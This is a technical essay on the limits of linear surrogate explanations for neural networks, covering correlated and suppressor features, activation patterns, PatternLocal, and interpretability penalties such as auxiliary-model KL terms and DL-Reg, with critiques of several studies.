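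To test their method, they computed 95% intervals from 100 samples and checked whether these contained the coefficients estimated from 10,000 samples. The intervals did so 91% to 97% of the time for LIME and 88% to 98% for KernelSHAP, depending on the dataset. This is good evidence that the intervals measure sampling error correctly, but no evidence about how well the linear surrogate fits the model it explains, because the 10,000-sample coefficients came from the same linear method.

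Stable coefficients don't show that a linear surrogate fits the model well. For f = x² with inputs spread evenly around zero, the slope is reliably close to zero in large samples, but the surrogate explains none of the variation in f. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) nevertheless repeats each LIME explanation ten times and treats stable coefficients as a sign that the linear approximation works well.

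A bootstrap interval also treats the neighbourhood as fixed. On census data, Burger compared LIME's sampling with a method that resampled whole records, and the top-ranked feature changed in 90% of evaluations. The two methods sampled over different ranges and in different ways, so the cause is unclear, but an interval from either method alone would not have revealed the disagreement.

### The scikit-learn wage example

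scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, part of the documentation for a popular Python library, works through many of these choices on real data. It uses a 1985 survey of 534 American workers and fits a linear model to the logarithm (base 10) of their hourly wages. This is a label-trained model, but an analyst would read a surrogate's coefficients in the same way.

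The table shows five of the coefficients, fitted with almost no penalty. The standard deviations are for all 534 workers.

| Feature | Coefficient | Standard deviation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a union member | −0.117 | 0.38 | −0.04 |
| Male | 0.091 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Education (years) | 0.055 | 2.62 | 0.14 |
| Experience (years) | 0.035 | 12.38 | 0.43 |
| Age (years) | −0.031 | 11.73 | −0.36 |

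Union membership appears to matter most from the raw coefficients, but after scaling, experience, age and education have far larger coefficients. The documentation describes the coefficients as dollars per hour, which is wrong because the model predicts the logarithm of the wage. A coefficient of 0.055 for education means that wages are about 13% higher for each extra year of education, with the other features fixed.

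The page also illustrates the problem with categories. The model includes a column for every racial group as well as an intercept, so only the differences between groups are meaningful. In another version of the page, scikit-learn's coefficients for race are all 0.000022 lower, probably because of numerical rounding, but the differences between groups are identical. The coefficient for clerical work is 0.000094 in one version and 0.000043 in the other, so a reader who took it literally would think its effect had halved.

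To see how stable the coefficients are, scikit-learn splits the workers into five parts and fits the model five times, leaving out a different part each time. It repeats this with five random divisions. Across the 25 fits, the coefficients for age and experience vary widely, and when one is positive, the other is negative. Removing age from the model makes the coefficient for experience much more stable. The spread between such fits understates the sampling error because any two fits in the same division share most of their workers. For a simple average, the standard deviation across fits would be only about half the standard error.

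The instability arises because age in the survey is almost exactly education plus experience plus 6. Raising the coefficient for age and lowering the other two by the same amount therefore hardly changes any prediction. A worker who gains a year of experience also gets a year older, so the combined effect is 0.035 − 0.031 = 0.004, or about 1% higher wages. Multiplying this by the standard deviation of experience gives only 0.05, compared with 0.43 in the table. The scaled ranking fixed the units problem but still greatly exaggerated the importance of age and experience.

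A ridge penalty chosen by cross-validation makes these two coefficients positive, smaller and more stable. The Lasso keeps one feature and removes the other, and their coefficients still vary a lot between fits. A reader who saw only one Lasso fit could easily conclude that the removed feature had nothing to do with wages.

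## Correlated features and coefficients that mislead

A surrogate can match a network's predictions almost perfectly and still mislead a reader about individual features. This happens mainly when features are correlated. Sometimes many sets of coefficients fit equally well. In other cases one set clearly fits best but puts weight on a feature unrelated to the outcome.

### Duplicated features

Suppose a lender's records contain each borrower's income twice, as x1 and x2, and the network computes f = 3x1. Since x1 and x2 are always equal, the surrogate g = ax1 + (3 − a)x2 matches the network exactly for any a. The coefficients could be (3, 0), (0, 3) or even (−97, 100), and R² would be 1 each time.

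The fitting method then determines which coefficients the reader sees. A ridge penalty splits the weight equally, because equal coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. The Lasso penalises the sum of absolute values, which is the same for every split in which neither coefficient is negative, so its result depends on details of the algorithm.

Near-copies of a feature are more common than exact copies. If the network is exactly linear, least squares can still recover (3, 0), because any other pair of coefficients leaves some error. But if the network is nonlinear, the fitted coefficients vary between samples, and a correlation of ρ between two features multiplies this variation by roughly 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is about 7 when ρ = 0.99.

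In a gene simulation by Chen and colleagues, spreading credit over correlated genes helped to find the true ones. The Elastic Net, which combines the ridge and Lasso penalties, did this about as well as Shapley values. Preparing the Shapley values took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds.

### Inputs that never occur

LIME and KernelSHAP usually avoid the ambiguity by changing each feature independently. When x1 and x2 vary separately, the network f = 3x1 gets the coefficients (3, 0) and f = 3x2 gets (0, 3). The drawback is that the analyst queries the network about borrowers with two different incomes.

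Training barely constrains what a network does with such inputs. For example, a network could compute 3x1 + 10(x1 − x2)², which equals 3x1 for every real borrower. If the analyst draws x1 and x2 independently from a standard normal distribution, the surrogate's coefficients are still (3, 0), but λ falls from 1 to 0.01. Almost all of the variation comes from the squared term, which is zero for every real borrower.

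The problem remains when the features are strongly but not perfectly correlated. If x1 and x2 are standard normal with a correlation of 0.99, they differ by less than 0.42 in 99.7% of real inputs, but in only 24% of inputs whose features are drawn independently. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows the same effect in a scatter plot, where some of the queried points lie far from the training data and the model has to extrapolate.

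Keeping the correlations avoids impossible inputs but can assign importance to features the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health survey data to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, but not body mass index (BMI). Shapley values that break correlations gave BMI zero importance, while those that keep them gave it some because BMI is correlated with the model's inputs.

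### Reporting a range of coefficients

When many linear models fit about equally well, the analyst can report what they have in common. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) proposes reporting the lowest and highest reliance on each feature among all models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's. The paper calls this range "model class reliance".

The same idea works for coefficients. Take f = 3x1 with two standard normal features, and accept any linear model whose mean squared error is at most 1% of the variance of f. The acceptable coefficients are:

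| Correlation of x1 and x2 | Coefficient of x1 | Coefficient of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 to 3.3 | −0.3 to 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 to 3.7 | −0.7 to 0.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 to 5.1 | −2.1 to 2.1 |
| 0.999 | −3.7 to 9.7 | −6.7 to 6.7 |

At a correlation of 0.99, an analyst can barely tell from the data which feature matters. But the sum of the two coefficients stays between 2.7 and 3.3, so the analyst can still report the effect of raising both features together.

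In *Feature Importance via Sets of Locally Performant Linear Models*, Tohidian, Hill and colleagues (2026) extend model class reliance to local explanations. Their method, ℓ-MCR, searches for neighbourhoods around an input where the model or the data behave stably, then computes the range of feature reliance over all near-optimal linear models there. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, it found local patterns that global methods missed.

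A range is more informative than one arbitrary set of coefficients, but its width depends on the tolerance. In the example above, accepting four times as much squared error doubles the width of every range. The analyst should therefore report the tolerance with the range.

### How a useless feature gets a large coefficient

A suppressor variable is unrelated to the target, but a model can use it to cancel noise in another feature. In the simplest case, s is the target, d is a disturbance unrelated to s, and the features are

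x1 = s + d and x2 = d

Subtracting the second feature from the first gives s exactly, so the best linear model is x1 − x2, with coefficients (1, −1). The least-squares formula gives the same result. If s and d both have variance 1, then

Cov(x) = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], Cov(x, s) = (1, 0), and β = Cov(x)⁻¹ Cov(x, s) = (1, −1)

Half of the total absolute weight falls on x2, which on its own contains no information about s. Alone, x1 explains half of the variance in s, and the two features together explain all of it. A network that learned this task perfectly would compute x1 − x2, and its surrogate would have the same coefficients.

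Examining the range of near-optimal models would not reveal the problem here, because with the same 1% tolerance the coefficient of x2 must lie between −1.14 and −0.86.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) studied a more general version in which the noise in the two features is correlated but not identical. They derived formulas for many explanation methods and found that gradients, LIME, the usual forms of SHAP and several others give the suppressor a nonzero score. They also note that the suppressor's coefficient can be more than twice the informative feature's, but this depends on the units. In their two-feature model, the suppressor always ranks below the informative feature once we multiply each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation.

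Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example. A doctor tests for diabetes by measuring blood glucose, but the patient has ignored instructions and eaten breakfast. In their simulation, glucose equals 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate in the breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15% of patients and is unrelated to breakfast. The log-odds of diabetes then work out as

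0.4 · glucose − 0.16 · carbohydrate − 43.7

At a glucose reading of 130, a patient who ate 30 grams of carbohydrate has a 97% chance of diabetes, while one who ate 80 grams has a 1% chance. The large breakfast accounts for the high reading, so diabetes is a less likely explanation. A surrogate would correctly reproduce the coefficient of −0.16, but a reader could wrongly conclude that big breakfasts protect against diabetes.

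Glucose in this example is a collider, a variable that two others both affect. Among patients with the same glucose level, breakfast and diabetes are related, even though they are unrelated among patients in general.

### The activation pattern

In 2014, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, proposed replacing the coefficients with an activation pattern:

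a = Cov(x) β

This formula, often written Σw, gives the covariance of each feature with the linear model's output. In the suppressor example it gives

a = (2 · 1 + 1 · (−1), 1 · 1 + 1 · (−1)) = (1, 0)

The suppressor gets zero because the output is s, and x2 is unrelated to s.

A global surrogate's least-squares coefficients are Cov(x)⁻¹ Cov(x, f), so multiplying them by Cov(x) gives Cov(x, f), the covariance of each feature with the network's output. The analyst can compute this directly, without fitting the linear model. Multiplying by Cov(x) also removes the ambiguity of duplicated features. If both copies have variance 1 and their coefficients sum to 3, every split (a, 3 − a) produces the same pattern, (3, 3).

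The pattern is computed one feature at a time, so it misses features that matter only in combination. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Their product is uncorrelated with either feature, although the two together determine it completely. Martin and Haufe make this argument with features coded as 0 and 1, but with that coding each feature is correlated with the product, so their example doesn't work as printed. The surrogate's coefficients also miss these features, because they too are zero when the output is a product of −1/1 features.

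Brain researchers use activation patterns because noise is often correlated across brain regions. For example, in *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*, Giubergia, Mascheretti and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to distinguish children with dyslexia from typical readers by the connections between brain regions. They converted the classifiers' weights into activation patterns because the weights have no direct neurophysiological interpretation.

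### PatternLocal

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extended the activation pattern to local surrogates. Their method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear surrogate g around the input x*, for example with LIME. It then takes real training examples, gives more weight to those near x*, and computes

a = Cov(x, g) / (Var(g) + γ)

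where γ is a penalty that stabilises the result. The formula uses the surrogate's output instead of the true labels, so the result still depends on the network.

They illustrate it with a version of the XOR problem, in which the answer depends on whether two signals have the same sign. The signals s1 and s2 and the disturbance d are independent, and the features are

x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d

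The class is the sign of s1s2, which a network can recover by computing (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3). The gradient of this function is (s2, s1, s1 − s2). At a point where s1 = 1 and s2 = −1, it equals (−1, 1, 2), so the suppressor x3 has the largest coefficient. If d has variance σ², the covariance of x3 with the surrogate's output is

σ²(β1 − β2 + β3) = σ²(−1 − 1 + 2) = 0

and PatternLocal gives x3 a score of zero.

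But this calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, which change when nearby examples are given more weight. If all three variables are standard normal and the weights are Gaussian with width ν, the score of x3 at this point is 2/(1 + ν²) times that of x2.

| Width ν | PatternLocal scores, scaled so that x2 gets 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | (−1, 1, 1.98) |
| 1 | (−1, 1, 1) |
| 3 | (−1, 1, 0.2) |
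| 10 | (−1, 1, 0.02) |

In a very small neighbourhood the features are almost uncorrelated, so PatternLocal returns nearly the same coefficients as the surrogate. It removes the suppressor only when the neighbourhood is wide enough to include the correlations that created the problem. The explanation then combines coefficients that describe the network near x* with covariances from most of the dataset.

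Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS, a set of artificial images with known correct explanations. Each 64 × 64 image contains one or two block shapes and background noise, and the network has to classify the image by its shapes. In some versions the noise is correlated between pixels, so background pixels act as suppressors. PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other methods on the XOR task. It also outperformed them when the shapes moved and rotated, provided the noise was uncorrelated. With correlated noise, two simple edge detectors that ignore the network matched or beat PatternLocal on the moving shapes.

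Their second test used 7,500 brain scans with artificial lesions. A network classified the lesions as regular or irregular in shape, and a good explanation should highlight the lesions. The table shows two measures, and lower is better for both. The first is how far the importance would have to move on average to match the lesions, as a fraction of the largest distance in the image. The second is the share of importance that falls outside the lesions. Integrated Gradients averages the network's gradients between a baseline image and the actual one.

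| Method | Distance, all regions | Outside lesions, all regions | Distance, top regions | Outside lesions, top regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |

When all regions are included, PatternLocal is barely better than LIME and worse than Integrated Gradients. It has the shortest distance only when regions are limited to those with a score above 0.9, and even then 83% of the importance falls outside the lesions. Part of this error is unavoidable because the image regions don't follow the lesions' edges. Still, these results do not support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks.

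The tests also favoured PatternLocal because it had more settings to tune. Gjølbye and colleagues chose each method's settings by comparing its explanations with the correct ones on separate validation images. PatternLocal had four settings, LIME had one and several other methods had none. An analyst with a real network has no correct explanations to tune against, and the XOR example shows how much the width can matter.

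### Whether weight on a suppressor is an error

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the target. By this standard, any importance that an explanation assigns to a suppressor is a false positive.

However, a network that computes x1 − x2 does use x2. If a faulty sensor reported x2 as zero for everyone, the output would become s + d, and its R² against the target would fall from 1 to 0. An engineer who maintains the system needs to know about this dependence, which the coefficient of −1 shows and the pattern's zero does not. For most applications, Chen and colleagues also prefer explanations that are true to the model.

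Haufe and colleagues question what it means to "use" a feature in such cases. If the disturbance d changes in the real world, x1 and x2 change together and the output stays the same. The output is therefore unrelated to x2, even though x2 appears in the formula.

Both sides are right, but they are answering different questions. The duplicated income shows the reverse problem, because the activation pattern gives credit to a copy that the network ignores:

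| Question about x2 | Suppressor, f = x1 − x2 | Unused copy, f = 3x1 |
|---|---|---|
| How does the output change if only the entry for x2 rises by 1? | −1 | 0 |
| What is the covariance of x2 with the output? | 0 | 3 |

We can answer the first question with independent perturbations and the second with the activation pattern. The −1 is not a false positive if the first question is the relevant one, and the 3 is not evidence that the network uses x2.

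The difference matters for protected attributes such as sex. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a disease that is equally common in men and women but has a blood marker whose normal level differs by sex. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so sex gets a large coefficient. A clinician might wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease, or an auditor that the model treats one sex as higher-risk. Removing sex from the model would create a bias, because the sex with the higher normal level would then appear to be at greater risk.

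*Regional Explanations* takes a middle position by proposing that a local method should give no credit to a feature that neither affects the output nor depends statistically on features that do. This rule would allow credit for both the suppressor and the unused copy. LIME and local Shapley values can break even this weaker rule when the features are independent and the computations are exact.

Reporting both the coefficient and the pattern is therefore sensible. A large coefficient with a pattern near zero suggests a suppressor, while a coefficient near zero with a large pattern suggests a proxy for another feature.

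### Why a coefficient is not the effect of an intervention

Neither number necessarily measures the effect of changing the feature in the real world. Suppose a lender randomly assigns borrowers to between zero and five budgeting sessions. Each session increases a borrower's savings by £200 on average, and each extra £100 of savings lowers the risk of default by 0.5 percentage points. The sessions have no other effect. Savings are a mediator, a variable through which the sessions affect the outcome.

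A network needs only savings to predict the risk perfectly. Its surrogate gives savings a coefficient of −0.5 per £100 and sessions a coefficient of zero. A manager who read the zero as the effect of the sessions might cancel them, even though each session lowers a borrower's risk by one percentage point.

Leaving savings out of the surrogate gives sessions the correct coefficient of −1. But leaving out a feature can also create an error, as leaving out income did in the credit card example.

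Random assignment does not always make the coefficient safe to interpret either. If the doctor in the diabetes example assigned breakfasts at random, the coefficient of carbohydrate would still be −0.16, because the model also includes glucose. Which features to include therefore depends on which variables affect which, and we cannot learn this from how well the surrogate fits the network.

Martin and Haufe use this causal information directly. Their cc-Shapley values measure how much a feature reveals about the target when an intervention sets the other features, rather than when someone observes them. An intervention on glucose breaks its link with breakfast and diabetes, so carbohydrate gets a score of zero. In another simulated example, a high BMI increases the risk of diabetes. Ordinary Shapley values based on observed correlations gave BMI a negative score, while cc-Shapley correctly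 gave it a positive one.

The method requires a causal diagram of all the features and the target, and it assumes that no hidden variable affects more than one of them. It also needs two fitted models for every combination of the other features. With 20 features, there are more than 500,000 such combinations for each feature.

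## Penalising a network for departing from a linear model

A linear model can also help train a network, through a penalty added to the loss. This penalty has two main versions. An auxiliary-model penalty pulls the network's predictions towards a linear model that the analyst fixed beforehand. DL-Reg, a method from 2020, pulls them towards the linear model that currently fits the network best.

### Why an auxiliary-model penalty amounts to new labels

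Suppose a network outputs a probability f(x) that some event happens, and y is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. The auxiliary model is a logistic regression that gives the probability g(x). For each example, the penalised loss is

−y ln f − (1 − y) ln(1 − f) + α[g ln(g/f) + (1 − g) ln((1 − g)/(1 − f))]

The first two terms are the ordinary logistic loss. The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from g to f, which is zero when the two probabilities agree and grows as f moves away from g. Collecting the terms that contain f gives

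−(y + αg) ln f − (1 − y + α(1 − g)) ln(1 − f)

plus a part that depends only on g, which training cannot change. The two multipliers add up to 1 + α. Dividing by 1 + α therefore gives an ordinary logistic loss, with a mixed target in place of y:

t = (y + αg)/(1 + α)

So the penalty has the same effect as changing the labels, provided the loss and the penalty use the same examples. At α = 1, an example with y = 1 and g = 0.2 gets the label 0.6.

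Yu, Yao and colleagues showed this equivalence for speech recognisers in *KL-Divergence Regularized Deep Neural Network Adaptation For Improved Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2013). They adapted a network to new data while keeping its outputs close to those of the original network, so their reference model was not linear, but the derivation works for any fixed g. *Empirical Evaluation of Speaker Adaptation on DNN based Acoustic Model* (2018) uses weights of 1 − ρ for the labels and ρ for the reference model, which corresponds to ρ = α/(1 + α). This scale is easier to interpret because it gives the labels' weight directly, which is only 11% when α = 8.

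If the event has true probability p for people with certain features, the output that minimises the penalised loss is (p + αg)/(1 + α). The table shows this output when p is 0.8 and the auxiliary model's output, g, is 0.5.

| α | Weight on g | Ideal output | KL divergence from g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.800 | 0.223 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.650 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.575 | 0.011 |
| 8 | 89% | 0.533 | 0.002 |

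More data would not correct these errors, because the targets are wrong. The errors can also change decisions. If g were 0.4, the ideal output would fall below 0.5 once α exceeded 3, and the network would predict survival for a group of patients in which 80% die.

The advantage is that the mixed targets are less noisy than the labels. In this group, the labels have a standard deviation of 0.4, but the targets have one of only 0.2 at α = 1, because g is the same for everyone with the same features. To see when this is worth the bias, suppose the network effectively averages the targets of n similar people. Its expected squared error is then

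(α²(p − g)² + p(1 − p)/n)/(1 + α)²

which is smallest at α = p(1 − p)/(n(p − g)²). With ten similar people and a true risk of 0.8, the best α is about 0.18 if g is 0.5, but 6.4 if g is 0.75. Nobody knows p in practice, but the formula shows that a large α makes sense only if there is little data and the auxiliary model is nearly right.

### Predicting survival in multiple myeloma

*Interpretable Multiple Myeloma Prognosis with Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Data* (Rachidi, Bozorgpanah and colleagues, March 2026) tested this penalty on the records of 812 Helsinki University Hospital patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of plasma cells. The network had to predict which patients would die within five years of diagnosis from their age, 16 blood measurements and the percentage of plasma cells in their bone marrow. Of the 812 patients, 417 died within that time.

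They divided the patients at random into three groups:

- 122 patients to fit the coefficients of the auxiliary model;
- 568 patients to train the network, tune its settings and choose the auxiliary model's features;
- 122 patients to test the results.

The auxiliary model was a logistic regression on two features. The paper's abstract says these were chosen manually, but its methods section describes a search through all pairs of candidate features for the lowest validation loss. The search selected age and lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that doctors already use to stage the disease. Networks were then trained with α from 1 to 8.

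| Model | Accuracy on the 568 patients | Accuracy on the test set | Correct test predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary model | 0.646 | 0.697 | 85 of 122 |
| Network without a penalty | 0.736 | 0.689 | 84 of 122 |
| Best penalised network | Not reported | 0.721 | 88 of 122 |

The best penalised network classified only four more patients correctly than the network without a penalty. The standard error of an accuracy near 0.7 on 122 patients is about 4 percentage points, so a lead of 3 points could easily be chance. The accuracy of 0.721 is also the highest of eight test-set results, one for each value of α, and this selection favours the penalised network. If all eight networks had a true accuracy of 0.689 and made independent errors, the highest result would exceed 0.689 by about 6 points on average. Their errors were not independent, so the actual bias is smaller.

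These results therefore suggest that the penalty did little harm, which is unsurprising when the auxiliary model was about as accurate as the network. They don't show that the penalty improves accuracy. It is also unclear why a hospital would want the network, since the logistic regression needs only two measurements and a doctor can read all of its coefficients.

Rachidi and colleagues used Shapley values to rank the features by importance. Without a penalty, the level of lambda free light chains (fragments of antibodies) ranked first, followed by age and LDH. With the penalty, age ranked first and LDH second at every α from 1 to 8. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the penalty makes the network rely on clinically important features.

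But the new ranking follows from the choice of auxiliary model. A network that imitates a function of age and LDH has to depend on age and LDH, whether or not these are the best predictors. The study's second penalty produced a different ranking. It pulls each prediction towards the death rate among patients at the same disease stage, and the stages depend mainly on LDH, albumin and beta-2 microglobulin. Under this penalty, LDH ranked first and albumin second at every α. Age had been the most important feature under the first penalty, but under this one it fell from second place to as low as twelfth. Accuracy fell steadily as the second penalty grew, apart from a small recovery around α = 2.

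Rachidi's *Explainable machine learning in cancer survival prediction* (2025), the master's thesis that preceded the study, used a different auxiliary model, based on age, haemoglobin and platelets. With α = 1, the network reached an accuracy of 0.705 and made the same yes-or-no prediction as the auxiliary model for 90.2% of test patients. This agreement rate is useful, but it ignores differences between probabilities on the same side of the threshold.

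### Explainability as predictability

Both myeloma projects use the method introduced in *Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Karakasidis and colleagues, 2020). Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. The explainable version adds a penalty for predictions that a particular user would find hard to anticipate.

Each example has a user signal u, which represents what the user knows about it. For instance, u might record whether a message contains certain offensive words. The penalty is the conditional entropy of the prediction given u, a measure of how uncertain the prediction remains once u is known. If predictions and signals follow a joint Gaussian distribution, the entropy rises and falls with the variance of the predictions that u leaves unexplained. For linear regression, Zhang and colleagues therefore use the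 penalty

min over a of the average of (f(x) − a·u)²

This measures how far the predictions are from the best multiple of the user signal. The myeloma penalty instead treats the auxiliary model's prediction as the signal and pulls the network towards that exact value. The difference matters because the formula above gives no penalty to a network that always predicts zero, which is perfectly predictable but useless. Zhang and colleagues show that when there is only one feature, their constraint only caps the size of the slope.

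They tested the idea on daily temperatures in Finland, predicting each day's maximum from its minimum. The error fell as they relaxed the constraint, until the slope reached its ordinary least-squares value. In a second experiment, they identified inappropriate tweets with a decision tree that first checked for five common words from such tweets. Its accuracy was 0.929. The user signal was the correct answer plus noise in the first experiment and came from word counts in the second. The experiments therefore show how to make predictions depend on a chosen signal, but they do not show that people understand the predictions better.

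Pfau and Jung (2024), in *Engineering Trustworthy AI*, describe adding a penalty, adding training examples and restricting the set of possible models as closely related ways to regularise a model. The mixed target shows that the first two can be exactly equivalent, because the auxiliary-model penalty has the same effect as adding α copies of each example with g(x) as the label.

### DL-Reg and the best-fitting linear model

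An auxiliary model requires a decision about which features should matter. Dialameh, Hamzeh and Rahmani (2020), in *DL-Reg*, avoid this decision by fitting a linear model to the network's own outputs during training. Their penalty is the squared error of that fit. For a single output, averaged over the inputs, it is

P(f) = min over linear g of E[(f(x) − g(x))²] = (1 − λ(f)) · Var(f)

The second equality follows from the definition of the linearity score λ(f), the share of the output's variance that the best linear surrogate reproduces.

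With squared error as the main loss, we can work out exactly what this penalty does to a flexible network with unlimited data. Write the true relationship as L + R, where L is its best linear approximation and R is the remainder. R is uncorrelated with every linear function, so the linear and nonlinear parts contribute separately to the loss. The linear part has no penalty, and the network learns it fully. If the network learns a fraction c of the remainder, the nonlinear part contributes

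(1 − c)² Var(R) + αc² Var(R)

which is smallest at c = 1/(1 + α). The ideal network is therefore L + R/(1 + α).

For the function 1 + x1 + x2 + x1x2 with independent standard normal inputs, the remainder is x1x2, and the penalty shrinks only this term. The last column shows how often raising x1 lowers the network's output.

| α | Coefficient of x1x2 | λ(f) | R² against the true function | Inputs with a negative slope in x1 |
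|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.667 | 1 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.889 | 0.917 | 2% |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.994 | 0.737 | Almost none |

A linear surrogate fits the network much better at α = 8, but the network is much less accurate. As Eshbaugh points out, λ(f) describes the function the network has learned, not the data, so a high score after such training is not evidence that the real relationship is linear.

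The penalty can also fall without any improvement in λ(f). If a network halves the spread of its outputs around their mean, the penalty falls to a quarter, but the linear surrogate explains the same share of the variance. The main loss usually discourages this, but measuring λ(f) separately on fresh inputs is still sensible.

### When the batch is smaller than the input

Networks normally train on small batches of examples, and DL-Reg fits a new linear model to each batch. Let X be the matrix of inputs in a batch, with one row per example and a column of ones for the intercept. If there are fewer examples than columns, the paper's formula for the linear model's coefficients is

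Z = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹f(X)

Multiplying by X gives the linear model's outputs:

XZ = XXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹f(X) = f(X)

The linear model reproduces the network's outputs exactly, so the penalty is zero whatever the network computes. It then has no effect on training.

This applies to the paper's own experiments. Dialameh and colleagues used batches of 128 CIFAR images with 3,072 input values each, and batches of 256 MNIST images with 784 values each. Their penalty weight on MNIST was 10⁻¹², so even a squared error of a million would add only 0.000001 to the loss.

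Their reported improvements are nevertheless large. The accuracy of DenseNet-121, an image classifier, rose from 93.25% to 95.63% on CIFAR-10. The accuracy of ResNet-152, trained on only 20,000 images from CIFAR-100, rose from 62.33% to 75.42%. On a version of ImageNet with 200 training images per class, DenseNet-121 improved from 62.9% to 70.5%.

The formula cannot explain the improvements on CIFAR. But the paper also describes a linear model that starts with random coefficients and changes whenever the network does. If the code updated this model gradually, instead of solving for it in each batch, the penalty would not have been zero and could have helped, though this would be a different method from the one in the formula. On MNIST, DL-Reg reached 98.69%, against 98.38% for a standard penalty on the size of the weights. Given DL-Reg's tiny penalty weight, this probably compares the standard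 penalty with almost no penalty.

The formula causes fewer problems for tables with few columns, but small batches still weaken the penalty. With 18 features and an intercept, a linear model fitted to 32 examples absorbs roughly 60% of the nonlinear part by chance, compared with about 7% for 256 examples. A better approach is to fit the linear model on a large set of unlabelled inputs and refit it periodically, keeping it fixed in between.

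### Penalties on slopes and average effects

Other penalties act on the network's derivatives. *Derivative-based regularization for regression* (2024) introduces DLoss, which estimates slopes from pairs of training examples and penalises the network when its derivatives differ from these estimates. Unlike DL-Reg, DLoss allows the network's slope to vary across inputs when the estimated slopes do.

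*DREG* (2026) penalises derivatives within each layer, most strongly where the units respond most to their inputs. It builds on older methods that penalise the size of the whole network's derivatives. A linear function's derivative is constant, though not necessarily small. DL-Reg gives f = 3x no penalty because it is linear, whereas a penalty on the squared derivative would be 9. Penalising the size of derivatives makes a network less sensitive to its inputs, but doesn't necessarily make a linear surrogate more accurate.

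*Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu, 2026) constrains only the average effect of selected features. Partial dependence is the network's average prediction when one feature is set to a given value and the other features keep their observed values. The user supplies the shape this average should follow, such as a straight line or a logarithm. The shape's parameters can stay fixed, as in an auxiliary model, or training can update them periodically, much as DL-Reg updates its linear model.

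In one experiment, networks predicted the strength of concrete and were penalised when the average relationship between predicted strength and age departed from a logarithmic curve. The penalty reduced the error most with 25 training examples and gave no advantage with 100. In another test, networks trained on concrete up to 15 days old were tested on older samples. Applying the penalty at the ages in the training data helped little or made the error worse, while applying it at evenly spaced ages across the full range greatly reduced the error. A penalty therefore needs to cover the inputs on which the network will make predictions.

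A penalty on average effects also does not restrict interactions. In the running example, the partial dependence on x1 is 1 + x1, which is a straight line, so the penalty would not shrink the x1x2 term.

### Choosing a penalty and its weight

The two main designs can lead to the same ideal output. Suppose the loss is squared error and the auxiliary model is the best linear fit to the labels on all the features. If L is that fit, R is the residual and α is the penalty weight, pulling the network towards the auxiliary model gives an ideal output of (L + R + αL)/(1 + α) = L + R/(1 + α), the same as with DL-Reg. The designs differ when the auxiliary model uses fewer features, is fitted to other data or has coefficients set by an expert.

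An auxiliary model is therefore better when there is reliable outside knowledge, such as a risk score that doctors have tested on thousands of other patients. If that knowledge is wrong, the network will learn the mistake. DL-Reg is better when the only aim is to make the network easier to approximate with a linear model, because it doesn't favour particular coefficients. Neither design distinguishes real interactions from noise, so both can remove the patterns that justified using a network.

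The usual way to choose α is to compare several values on validation data, leaving the test set until the end. Claes and colleagues did this with penalty weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on the ρ scale, which correspond to α = 1/3, 1 and 3. Including values below 1 is important. In the myeloma study, loss and penalty both changed most between α = 0 and α = 1, as expected from the mixed target, but Rachidi and colleagues tested no values in between.

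They justified their high values of α by the ratio between the loss and the penalty. That ratio is a poor guide to choosing α for this penalty, because the logistic loss includes randomness in the outcomes that no model can remove, so it stays large even when the predictions are ideal. Setting α = 8 gives the auxiliary model eight times as much weight as the labels, whatever the ratio.

The penalty also multiplies the whole objective by 1 + α. With plain gradient descent, each training step at α = 8 is therefore nine times as large as in ordinary training on the same mixed targets. Dividing the objective by 1 + α avoids this, so differences between networks reflect the targets and not the step size.

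The value of α with the lowest validation loss is best for accuracy, but it may leave the network harder to explain than the user wants. As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues describe minimising the loss subject to a limit on the penalty. For example, an analyst could decide how far the network may differ from the auxiliary model on average, then find the smallest α that keeps it within that limit.

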